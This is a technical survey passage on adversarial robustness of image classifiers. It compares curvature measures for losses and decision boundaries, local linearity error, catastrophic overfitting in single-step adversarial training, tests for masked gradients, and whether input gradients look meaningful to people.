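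| w | Size of gradient | Loss curvature | Curvature divided by gradient | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.052 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.420 | 1.76 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 10.0 | 1 |

Increasing w from 1 to 10 cuts the loss curvature by a factor of 43, but the classifier makes the same predictions and is exactly as easy to fool. Decreasing w from 1 to 0.1 has a similar effect, because the loss is also nearly flat when the classifier has little confidence in any of its predictions.

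Adversarial training may change a network's confidence as well as the shape of the function it computes, so the fall in the eigenvalues in the curvature profiles does not by itself prove that the scores became more linear. The attack results make greater linearity more plausible, because the fine-tuned network also had a much smaller gap between its accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under PGD.

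### Normalised curvature

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, raise a related concern. Robust models have small input gradients, and multiplying a function by a small constant shrinks its gradient and its Hessian together, so a small Hessian may say nothing about linearity. They propose dividing one by the other:

C(x) = ‖H‖ / (‖∇L‖ + a tiny constant)

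‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the constant prevents division by zero. C(x) is a rate of relative change, so over a short step of length s, the gradient changes by at most about s·C(x) times its own length.

Compared with standard training, adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using three PGD steps and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, reduced the average gradient norm from 19.7 to 8.0, a factor of 2.5, and the average Hessian norm from 6,062 to 501, a factor of 12. Normalised curvature, which adjusts the Hessian norm for the size of the gradient, fell from 271 to 64, a factor of about 4. Much of the drop in the Hessian norm therefore went together with smaller gradients, but not all of it. The factor of 4 is uncertain because the figures are averages over two runs and the standard network's normalised curvature has a spread of 75. The adversarial training was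 also mild, with a radius only a fifth of the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10.

These measurements don't use the step h, but they require a similar choice. Srinivas and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + exp(βa))/β, a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. They set β = 1,000, which turns each kink into a very narrow bend where the second derivative peaks at β/4 = 250. A smaller β would spread the same change of slope over a wider range and lower the peak.

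Normalised curvature only partly fixes the confidence problem. It cancels a constant that multiplies the loss, but w multiplies the score inside the softmax. In the example, normalised curvature equals wσ(wx), so it rises from 0.73 to 10 as w goes from 1 to 10. This makes the confident classifier look about 14 times more curved, whereas plain loss curvature makes it look 43 times flatter. For a confident classifier with linear scores, normalised curvature nearly equals the steepness of the score. Some of the fall from 271 to 64 could therefore come from scores that rise less steeply rather than scores that bend less.

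Normalised curvature has the clear advantage of depending less on whether the images come from the training or test set. Srinivas and colleagues found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, so a comparison of norms that mixed the two sets would be badly misleading. Normalised curvature differed by only 2.5% for the standard network. They leave the reason open, but the logistic example suggests a plausible one. A network is usually more confident on the images it trained on, which shrinks the gradient and the Hessian by nearly the same factor, so their ratio barely changes.

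### Principal curvatures of the boundary

Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number changes its confidence but not the curvature of its decision boundary, because the scores still tie at the same inputs. To define boundary curvature, let F(x) be the score of a rival class minus the score of the correct class. The boundary between the two classes is the surface F = 0, and the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to that surface and points toward the rival class's side.

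Now cut the surface with a flat plane that contains ∇F and some direction v along the boundary. The boundary appears in the cut as a curve, and its curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best at that point. A short calculation gives the value. Imagine walking along the curve at unit speed. F stays at zero all the way, so its second derivative along the walk is zero too:

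vᵀHv + ∇F · a = 0

Here H is the Hessian of F, not of the loss, and a is the acceleration of the walker. The acceleration back towards the correct class's side is therefore

κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

which is the curvature of the boundary in direction v. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, use this formula, apart from the choice of which score to subtract.

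A matrix called the shape operator collects the values for all directions. It describes how the perpendicular to the surface turns as one moves along the surface. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, of which a CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071. One way to write it is

S = PHP / ‖∇F‖, with P = I − nnᵀ and n = ∇F / ‖∇F‖

The matrix P removes the part of a vector that is perpendicular to the boundary. S is still a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, so it has one extra eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is zero, corresponds to the direction n, and has to be discarded.

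### Testing the formulas on a sphere

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* compares several published formulas for boundary curvature and describes its own as "uniquely correct". It tests them on a sphere of radius R, where every principal curvature equals 1/R. The test is easy to repeat by hand with F(x) = x·x − R², because the gradient is 2x, which has length 2R on the sphere, and the Hessian H is twice the identity matrix. A formula should also give the same answer when F is multiplied by 10, because this doesn't change the sphere.

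| Formula | Along the sphere | Along the sphere, F × 10 | Extra eigenvalue, perpendicular to the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, without dividing by ‖∇F‖ | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| PHP/‖∇F‖, P = I − nnᵀ | 1/R | 1/R | 0 |
| PHP/‖∇F‖, P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ | 1/R | 1/R | (1 − 4R²)²/R |
| Hessian of the cross-entropy loss | 1 | 10 | 1 + R² |
| Surface rewritten as a graph | 1/R | 1/R | none |

The undivided version, PHP, fails both tests. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses it to find the directions in which the boundary curves most. At a single point it gives the right directions, but the sizes of the curvatures depend on the scale of the scores, and an average over many points gives more weight to points where the scores are steep. Jetley and colleagues also leave out the projection P to save computation. The Hessian of the loss also fails,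 as expected, because it measures the curvature of the loss. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* includes this Hessian among the formulas for boundary curvature because the ResNet-18 curvature profiles are based on it.

The divided version with the proper projection passes both tests once the extra zero is removed. The errors that the paper presents as evidence against this formula are exactly 1/(nR) in n dimensions, because they come from averaging n − 1 exact answers with one zero that should have been excluded. With n = 2 and R = 1, for example, the reported error is 0.5. Fawzi and colleagues had already specified that only the nonzero eigenvalues count. The paper's appendix also derives the Hessian of F divided by ‖∇F‖ as the curvature along a surface, up to sign, on the way to its final formula.

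The version in Fawzi and colleagues' paper uses P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, probably by mistake, because ∇F should have length 1 there. It still gives 1/R in every direction along the sphere, but in the perpendicular direction it gives a spurious eigenvalue of 9 when R = 1, and of 159,201 after F is multiplied by 10. Using the printed formula literally and keeping all the nonzero eigenvalues would badly distort the result. The comparison overstates this problem, because it gives an average error of 24 for n = 2 and R = 1, while the printed formula yields 4.

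*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* takes a different route to the shape operator. It solves F = 0 for one coordinate, so that the surface becomes the graph of a function g of the other coordinates, and computes

S = −(I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹H_g / √(1 + ‖∇g‖²)

where H_g is the Hessian of g. This passes both tests and produces no extra eigenvalue. However, the printed expression for H_g has an index error. One of its terms should contain the mixed derivative of F with respect to the last coordinate and coordinate i, but has coordinate j instead. A sphere cannot reveal the mistake because all its mixed derivatives are zero. The surface x₁x₃ + x₂ = 0 does reveal it. At the point (1, 0, 0), both off-diagonal entries of H_g should be 1, and the printed expression gives 0 for one of them. The error is harmless if one first rotates the axes so that the last one lies along ∇F, a kind of rotation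 that the paper suggests for numerical reasons.

The graph formula and the properly projected Hessian give the same curvature, and neither is new. Goldman (2005), in *Curvature formulas for implicit curves and surfaces*, derived closed formulas for the curvature of surfaces defined by an equation, with some extensions to higher dimensions. *Differential Geometry of Implicit Surfaces*, a primer for computer graphics, covers the same problem.

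Curvature can also be defined without derivatives. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) finds the largest ball that fits inside a region and touches the boundary at a given point, takes the smallest such radius over the whole boundary, and defines curvature as one divided by that radius. For a sphere of radius R this is again 1/R, and rescaling the scores does not change it. But it gives a single worst-case number for the entire boundary, so it cannot show how many directions are curved or whether the bending is near an image.

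The divided formula can also help with the confidence problem in the loss. Fawzi and colleagues sometimes save computation by evaluating the formula at the image instead of at the nearest boundary point. It then describes how the surface of constant F through the image bends. For linear scores, the result is zero at any level of confidence, unlike loss curvature and normalised curvature.

### What the sign means

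Swapping the two classes in F, or measuring the perpendicular in the opposite direction, reverses the sign of every principal curvature. With F as defined here, positive curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image, as a sphere wraps around its centre, and negative curvature means that it bulges towards the image and recedes on either side of the nearest point. The 2017 paper on universal perturbations uses the same sign convention.

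In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, positive curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image x. The paper's description, "bowing inward towards x", could also fit a boundary that bulges towards the image. But the paper adds that the boundary point nearest the image can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds its distance from the image. This condition applies to a boundary that wraps around the image, because if it curved more tightly, some point to the side would be closer. The tip of a bulge towards the image can be the nearest point however sharply it curves.

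Published curvature signs therefore need to be read with care. Fawzi and colleagues write that average curvature is negative near natural images and positive near adversarial ones, but their table lists positive values for 97% and 94% of natural images in the two networks they tested. Either way, the sign reverses when the boundary is viewed from the adversarial side, because a surface that bulges towards a point on one side wraps around a point on the other.

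### Measured boundary curvature

A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so its exact curvature is zero wherever it is defined. As Jetley and colleagues point out, finite differences measure the curvature of a smoothed version of the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the boundary's curvature for two small convolutional networks with standard training, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, and a few were clearly positive or negative.

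The boundary curved in largely the same directions from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues estimated these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved along them near images not used in the estimate. The network was more vulnerable along these directions, since the part of an adversarial perturbation within the 200 most curved shared directions had about 0.6 of the perturbation's total length, compared with 0.25 for random noise.

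Because of this concentration, how curved the boundary looks depends on the slice plotted. The universal-perturbation paper found that slices along random directions looked very flat, while slices along a universal perturbation (a single change that fools the network on most images) were strongly curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a random direction as one axis of the slices they drew before and after adversarial fine-tuning, so those slices probably miss the directions in which the original boundary bends most.

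*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* covers more directions, comparing a standard and a robust ResNet-50 along ten adversarial directions for each of 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, five from each class. Both networks use ELU activations to give real second derivatives, because ELU follows an exponential curve for negative inputs instead of staying at zero as ReLU does. This had little effect on clean or robust accuracy. The resulting curvatures do not depend on a step h, but they describe somewhat different networks from the usual ReLU ones.

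The robust network's boundary was flatter than the standard network's, both between an image and its adversarial examples and farther away, between pairs of test images. The difference was larger close to the images. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In the standard network, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative, which, under the sign convention above, means the boundary mostly bulges towards them.

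The paper then restricts the shape operator S to small subspaces. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the restricted operator is QSQᵀ, and its eigenvalues describe the curvature within that subspace. The curvatures were large in subspaces spanned by adversarial directions, and adversarial training reduced them strongly. They were much smaller in random subspaces, where the two networks also differed less.

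The weak result in random directions is expected from the earlier profiles. The curvature along a random direction in the boundary is, on average, the mean of all 3,071 principal curvatures. If one of them were 10 and the rest zero, the average curvature along a random direction would be about 0.003. A large change in a few directions therefore barely changes this average, and positive and negative curvatures also cancel.

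A smaller check on a WideResNet-70-16, with ten images and eight adversarial directions, gave largely the same pattern. Curvatures were lower overall on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but the robust MNIST network's boundary was more curved in the adversarial directions than the robust CIFAR-10 network's.

Part of the flattening may result from the greater distance. If the boundary around an image were enlarged fivefold without changing shape, every distance would be five times as long and every curvature one fifth as large. The robust ResNet-50's median distance is at least twice the standard one's and perhaps ten times as large, so enlargement alone could reduce curvature by the same factor. The upper limit on positive curvature at the nearest point also falls with distance, from 10 at a distance of 0.1 to 2 at a distance of 0.5. Multiplying each curvature by its distance would remove the effect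 of enlargement, but the paper compares the curvatures without this correction. Its results are good evidence that the robust boundary bends less per unit of distance, but weaker evidence that its shape is straighter once size is accounted for.

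## Measuring local linearity and detecting masked gradients

The local linearity error γ(ε, x) is the largest gap between the loss and its first-order approximation at the image x, measured over the whole region that an attack may search, whereas the Hessian describes curvature only at a single point. When the error is large, the input gradient can be a poor guide to the loss nearby, so tests with FGSM and PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. Researchers call such gradients masked, or obfuscated.

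### The largest gap within the radius

Qin and colleagues estimate γ with a version of PGD that increases the gap instead of the loss. The search has to start away from δ = 0, where the gap and its slope are both zero. It takes 50 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, and moves δ back inside the radius whenever a step takes it outside. If the search stops at a poor local maximum, the estimate is too small, so a rough loss surface can look smoother than it is.

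Suppose the input is one-dimensional and the loss is quadratic, so that L(x + δ) = L(x) + aδ + νδ²/2, with ν positive. Subtracting the first-order approximation leaves νδ²/2, which is largest at δ = ±ε, so γ = νε²/2. For a fixed ε, γ is therefore proportional to the second derivative ν and doesn't depend on the slope a.

The two measures differ when the loss has kinks. In the earlier example, the loss is flat up to a distance of 0.01 from the image and then rises with slope 1. With ε = 0.03, it rises by 0.02 at the edge of the region, where the first-order approximation predicts no change, so γ = 0.02. The second derivative at the image is zero despite the kink. γ also doesn't require choosing a step h, because the attack radius sets the scale. γ never decreases as ε grows, so comparisons between networks need the same norm and ε.

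When γ is small, the loss at the FGSM point is also close to the worst loss in the region, falling short by at most 2γ. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, FGSM raises the first-order approximation of the loss by ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, the most that any allowed perturbation can. The worst loss is therefore at most L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ + γ, and the loss at the FGSM point is at least L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ − γ.

### Weak and strong training attacks

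Qin and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using 1 to 16 PGD steps per update, and tracked γ on the training images. They then attacked each network with 200 steps from 20 random starting points, targeting each wrong class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | γ, order of magnitude | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
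| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

For an image with γ = 0.1, the FGSM loss is within 0.2 of the worst-case loss. A γ of 10 gives no useful guarantee, since a network that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. Adversarial training makes the loss nearly linear only if its attack is strong enough, and an attack that is too weak is hard to detect from clean accuracy.

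The number of steps only partly determines an attack's strength. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) successfully trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with two-step PGD at the same radius, using steps of ε/2, but two-step training failed at larger radii.

Qin and colleagues' comparison has no standard network in it. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, provide one for ImageNet, using Swin Transformers, a modern vision architecture. Their linearity error is a different quantity. It takes two random perturbations η₁ and η₂ within ℓ∞ 4/255 and a random weight α between 0 and 1, and averages

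[αL(x + η₁) + (1 − α)L(x + η₂) − L(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂)]²

If the loss is linear, its value at a point between two perturbed images is the weighted average of its values at those images, so the bracket is zero. Over 10,000 validation images, the mean was 3.55 × 10⁻³ for the standard network and 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ for one trained with three-step PGD.

That is a factor of about 430, but the error is squared, so in units of loss the factor is about 21. Random perturbations also mostly miss the few directions in which the loss curves strongly, so this measure could be small for a network with a large γ. Even the robust network's loss was far from exactly linear. Its input gradient, which would stay constant if the loss were linear, grew considerably along the path from an image to its adversarial example.

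### Gradient alignment

A large γ does not always mean that the gradient misleads attacks. For the earlier classifier with one input, a score of wx and an image at x = 1, a radius of 1.5 reaches past the boundary at zero. At that radius, γ is about 0.26 for w = 1 and 5.0 for w = 10. Yet the gradient leads towards the boundary from every point, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation for either value of w. The large γ comes from the logistic loss, which is almost flat at a confidently classified image and steep on the wrong side of the boundary.

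Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the direction of the gradient and ignore its size. Their gradient alignment is the average of

cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

over images x and random perturbations η, with each entry of η drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. It equals 1 if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the region, and it is near 0 if gradients at nearby points are almost perpendicular. In the example with one input, it is 1 for every positive w.

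Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, propose a cheaper variant called PertAlign. It compares the gradient that produced the perturbation with the gradient at the perturbed image. Single-step training computes the first anyway, and the second needs only a small extension of the weight update. For a short step of size α in direction v, they derive

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖∇ₓL‖²

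where H is the Hessian of the loss and (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient. Like normalised curvature, this divides the Hessian's effect by the size of the gradient, but it counts only the bending that turns the gradient in a new direction.

### Catastrophic overfitting

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported an early sign that networks can overfit to FGSM. A network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but between 86% and 89% of FGSM examples. The paper called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network had learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

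*Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term catastrophic overfitting for a sudden collapse during training, in which accuracy under PGD drops to 0% even on the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ℓ∞ 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, found that the gap between the loss and its first-order approximation at the FGSM point also rose sharply at the collapse. The gap stayed negligible in a network trained with TRADES, which uses several attack steps.

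Teymourian and colleagues show where the loss bends by varying the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. The network's accuracy was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255, although a larger step in the same direction should do more harm if the loss is linear. Training had lowered the loss at about the distance of the training examples but left a region of high loss closer to the image. A full-size FGSM step jumps over this region, while PGD can find it with smaller steps. Kim and colleagues had described a similar distortion in 2020. In their account, which *ZeroGrad* (2021) summarises, FGSM examples always lie on the edge of the allowed region, and the network becomes vulnerable to smaller perturbations inside it.

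Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained with a perturbation size of 10/255. One filter became an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. A slight random change to the image then activated many ReLU units and changed the gradient's direction. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. They could not identify specific filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

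### Proposed causes

The length of the perturbation clearly matters. *Fast is better than free* recommended starting FGSM from a random point, arguing that this makes the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by making ten-step PGD change every colour value by the full 8/255, which removes much of the variety. Robust accuracy at that radius, measured using 50-step PGD with ten restarts, was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

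"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" argues that the random start helps because, after clipping, it shortens the perturbation to about the length of an FGSM step of 7/255, and the first-order approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with steps of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 under the same attack, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. Plain FGSM with steps of 8/255 reached only 36.4%. The random start only delays the collapse to larger radii, since training with it worked up to a radius of 9/255 and collapsed at 10/255.

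Teymourian and colleagues again blame a lack of variety in the perturbations, specifically their fixed step sizes and directions. The PGD experiment does not refute this, because it shows only that variety is unnecessary when the attack takes many steps. Their remedy, which draws a random step for each colour value, does not settle the question either, because it changes the perturbation's length as well as its variety.

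Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, blame gradients that are concentrated in a few pixels. They measure this with

PR₁ = (‖∇ₓL‖₁ / ‖∇ₓL‖₂)²

which ranges from 1, when a single colour value carries the whole gradient, to the number of dimensions d, when all contribute equally. The cosine of the angle between the FGSM perturbation and the gradient is √(PR₁/d). With PR₁ = 300 on CIFAR-10, the angle is about 72 degrees. FGSM then moves thousands of colour values by the full ε although most of them barely affect the first-order approximation, and it ends up far from the image.

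Their motivating evidence is that a WideResNet-28-10 collapsed with ℓ∞ training at 8/255 and stayed stable with ℓ2 training at 32/255. However, the ℓ2 radius is about 0.125, one fourteenth of the Euclidean length of 1.74 that the ℓ∞ radius allows, so shorter perturbations alone might explain the stability.

Other work develops the idea behind label leaking. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) computed perturbations from wrong labels. When the step size was close to ε, these perturbations helped the network predict those wrong labels, so they must carry label information. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen label. They added a term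 to the training objective that rewards distance between each perturbation and the running average for its class. This prevented the collapse at ℓ∞ 16/255, which is some evidence that a pattern shared within each class helps cause it. The resulting network was still weak, with 14.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. This loss could be a consequence of the network relying on label patterns in the perturbations, rather than a separate cause of the collapse.

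Training does little to repair the damage because it lowers only the loss on FGSM examples, which changes little when robustness collapses. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at ℓ∞ 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of the weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights, which were still robust, to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy.

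This is a better explanation of why the network stays collapsed than of why it collapses. Pan's theory assumes that the weights drift without a preferred direction, and Pan acknowledges that plain FGSM training violates this assumption.

The network seems to lose local linearity before it loses accuracy. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. In the run plotted by Teymourian and colleagues, the two alignment measures began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Checking accuracy once per epoch would miss both of these early signs.

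Collapse also depends on the dataset and the length of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used FGSM with a random start to train a Swin Transformer at 4/255 for 100 epochs. The model collapsed soon after epoch 43, and at epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under 100-step PGD.

Several single-step methods now avoid the problem on CIFAR-10. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast training methods on ResNet-18s under the same conditions. The best single-step method was NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. It reached 50.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% but took about 2.4 times as long.

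### Checks for masked gradients

The first check is to compare FGSM with many-step PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried two attacks of intermediate strength on their ResNet-18 at ℓ∞ 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

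Anyone who tested the original network with FGSM alone would have thought it was quite robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out the apparent paradox that the fine-tuned network is harder to fool, yet simple attacks work almost as well against it as elaborate ones.

A small gap is reassuring only if the PGD attack is strong. During the collapse that Pan tracked, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the network. The three-step attack used steps of 2/255, so it could move no more than 6/255 from its starting point, less than the radius of 8/255. Adding steps until accuracy stops falling is therefore worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues report a collapsed network whose accuracy at ℓ∞ 16/255 was 80.0% under FGSM, 11.4% under ten PGD steps, 6.8% under 20 and 3.7% under 50. AutoAttack reduced it to 0.1%.

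The next check is to add random restarts and change the loss that the attack maximises. An image then counts as robust only if every attempt fails. The cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes when a network is confident, so the attack can instead use the difference between two class scores, which avoids this problem.

Qin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-8 at ℓ∞ 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.8% under a common 20-step attack that uses the sign of the gradient, 54.0% when they maximised the score difference with 20 restarts, and 48.8% when they also targeted each wrong class separately. They suggest that even ordinary PGD training may mask gradients somewhat.

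The last check is an attack that does not use the network's gradients. AutoAttack includes one called Square, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. If it succeeds on images where gradient-based attacks fail, the gradients are probably misleading. A related test is to make adversarial examples on a different network and try them on this one.

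Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran such tests on a network trained with a penalty on large input gradients, which could mask gradients. At an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 4/255, the network's accuracy was 63.6% on transferred adversarial examples, 54% under 100-step PGD on the network itself and 51.6% under AutoAttack. The direct attacks were stronger than the transferred ones, as expected if the gradients are informative. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

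Many-step PGD can miss a collapse in robustness that AutoAttack reveals. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE, a single-step method that penalises nonlinearity, averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack over three runs, both at ℓ∞ 8/255, with standard deviations of 8.8 and 25.3 points. These figures would fit two normal runs and one collapsed run with about 37% accuracy under PGD and 3% under AutoAttack. The benchmark keeps the version of each network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so it can select one with masked gradients.

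## Measuring whether input gradients match what people see

Attacks use the input gradient to decide how to change pixels, but the gradient can also be displayed as an image. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed the loss gradients of standard and robust models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dogs and insects. The gradients looked like noise for the standard models but showed the object's edges for the robust ones. They only rescaled and clipped the gradients, whereas earlier methods had needed much more processing to produce anything recognisable from a standard network.

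Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with a radius far larger than in training. With a standard model, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original image, while with a robust model it often looked like a member of another class. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used this effect to generate images, fill in missing regions and sharpen low-resolution pictures by raising the class scores of one robust classifier per dataset.

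Researchers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for two different properties, and a network can do well on a test of one and badly on a test of the other. The first is that a single gradient, computed at a photograph, traces the object in it. The second is that a long series of gradient steps draws an object, although most of those steps start from images unlike any in the training data.

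### Why distance and gradient are linked in a linear model

Suppose the average images of two classes are μ₁ and μ₂, with difference Δ = μ₁ − μ₂, and a linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between them. Its input gradient is the weight vector w at every point. The ℓ2 distance from either average to the boundary is

|w·Δ| / (2‖w‖₂) = ½ ‖Δ‖₂ |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between w and Δ. The data fix the length of Δ, so training can increase the distance only by turning the gradient towards the difference between the classes. Displayed as a picture, that difference is one average image minus the other, which people have some chance of recognising.

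Standard training may not push the gradient to turn this way. Suppose images have two pixels, the second pixel is always zero, and the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ classify every such image identically. The averages are at distance 1 from the boundary with the score x₁, but only 1/√101, or about 0.10, with x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient of the second score, (1, 10), points mostly along a pixel that never varies in the data. Adversarial training perturbs that pixel too, so it penalises the useless weight on it.

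### Comparing the gradient with the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, built a measure on a similar relation. They define alignment as

α(x) = |x·∇z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖₂

where z is the score of the predicted class. This is the length of the image multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient. For a linear two-class classifier without a constant term, α(x) is exactly the boundary distance.

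A version of this result holds for ReLU networks without bias terms. Doubling the image doubles every score in such a network, so z(x) = x·∇z(x). Replacing z with the difference between the scores of the predicted class and the nearest competing class makes α(x) equal to the linear estimate of boundary distance that DeepFool computes in its first iteration. Most networks have bias terms, which break the equality.

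Etmann and colleagues tested the link between alignment and boundary distance on networks trained with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient instead of adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven penalty strengths. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median boundary distance with each of the three attacks they used to estimate that distance. On MNIST, it rose at first but then levelled off.

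The measure depends on how the pixels are encoded. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the boundary distance is 4 and the alignment is 5. If we subtract 3.5 from both pixel values and adjust b to keep every decision the same, the distance stays at 4 but the alignment falls to 0.1. On MNIST, where the background is zero, background pixels also contribute nothing to the product x·∇z, even if the network relies on the absence of ink there.

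A gradient that copies the photograph, background included, has the highest possible alignment but would show nothing about how the object differs from other classes. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains networks towards something like this gradient by pushing the loss gradient to be a multiple of the input. Its robustness argument covers only perturbations perpendicular to the input.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues instead compared the gradient with the edges in the image. Across 10,000 ImageNet validation images, they correlated the logarithm of the gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the edge strength there. The average correlation was −0.45 for a standard Swin Transformer and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. The standard network's gradient therefore tends to be larger in flat regions than along edges, even though it may look like noise. This measure ignores the gradient's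 sign.

### Judging generated images

The most direct test, which Tsipras and colleagues relied on, is to look at the images that a classifier's gradients produce. The result depends heavily on the starting image. For example, Santurkar and colleagues generated an image of a class by starting from a random sample of a Gaussian distribution fitted to that class's images, and such a sample already has some of the class's typical colours and layout.

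Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, made the test harder by starting from pure noise. For 18 CIFAR-10 networks, they followed the gradient of each class's log-probability until the network was at least 90% confident in that class. With a network that had 43.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, the images were unrecognisable for all ten classes. A network with 60.0% robust accuracy produced recognisable dogs and horses, and one with 71.1% also produced recognisable deer. The other classes still looked like noise. Stopping at 90% confidence may have ended the process before some images became recognisable, but the results suggest that robust networks' gradients are much less meaningful far from real photographs than near them.

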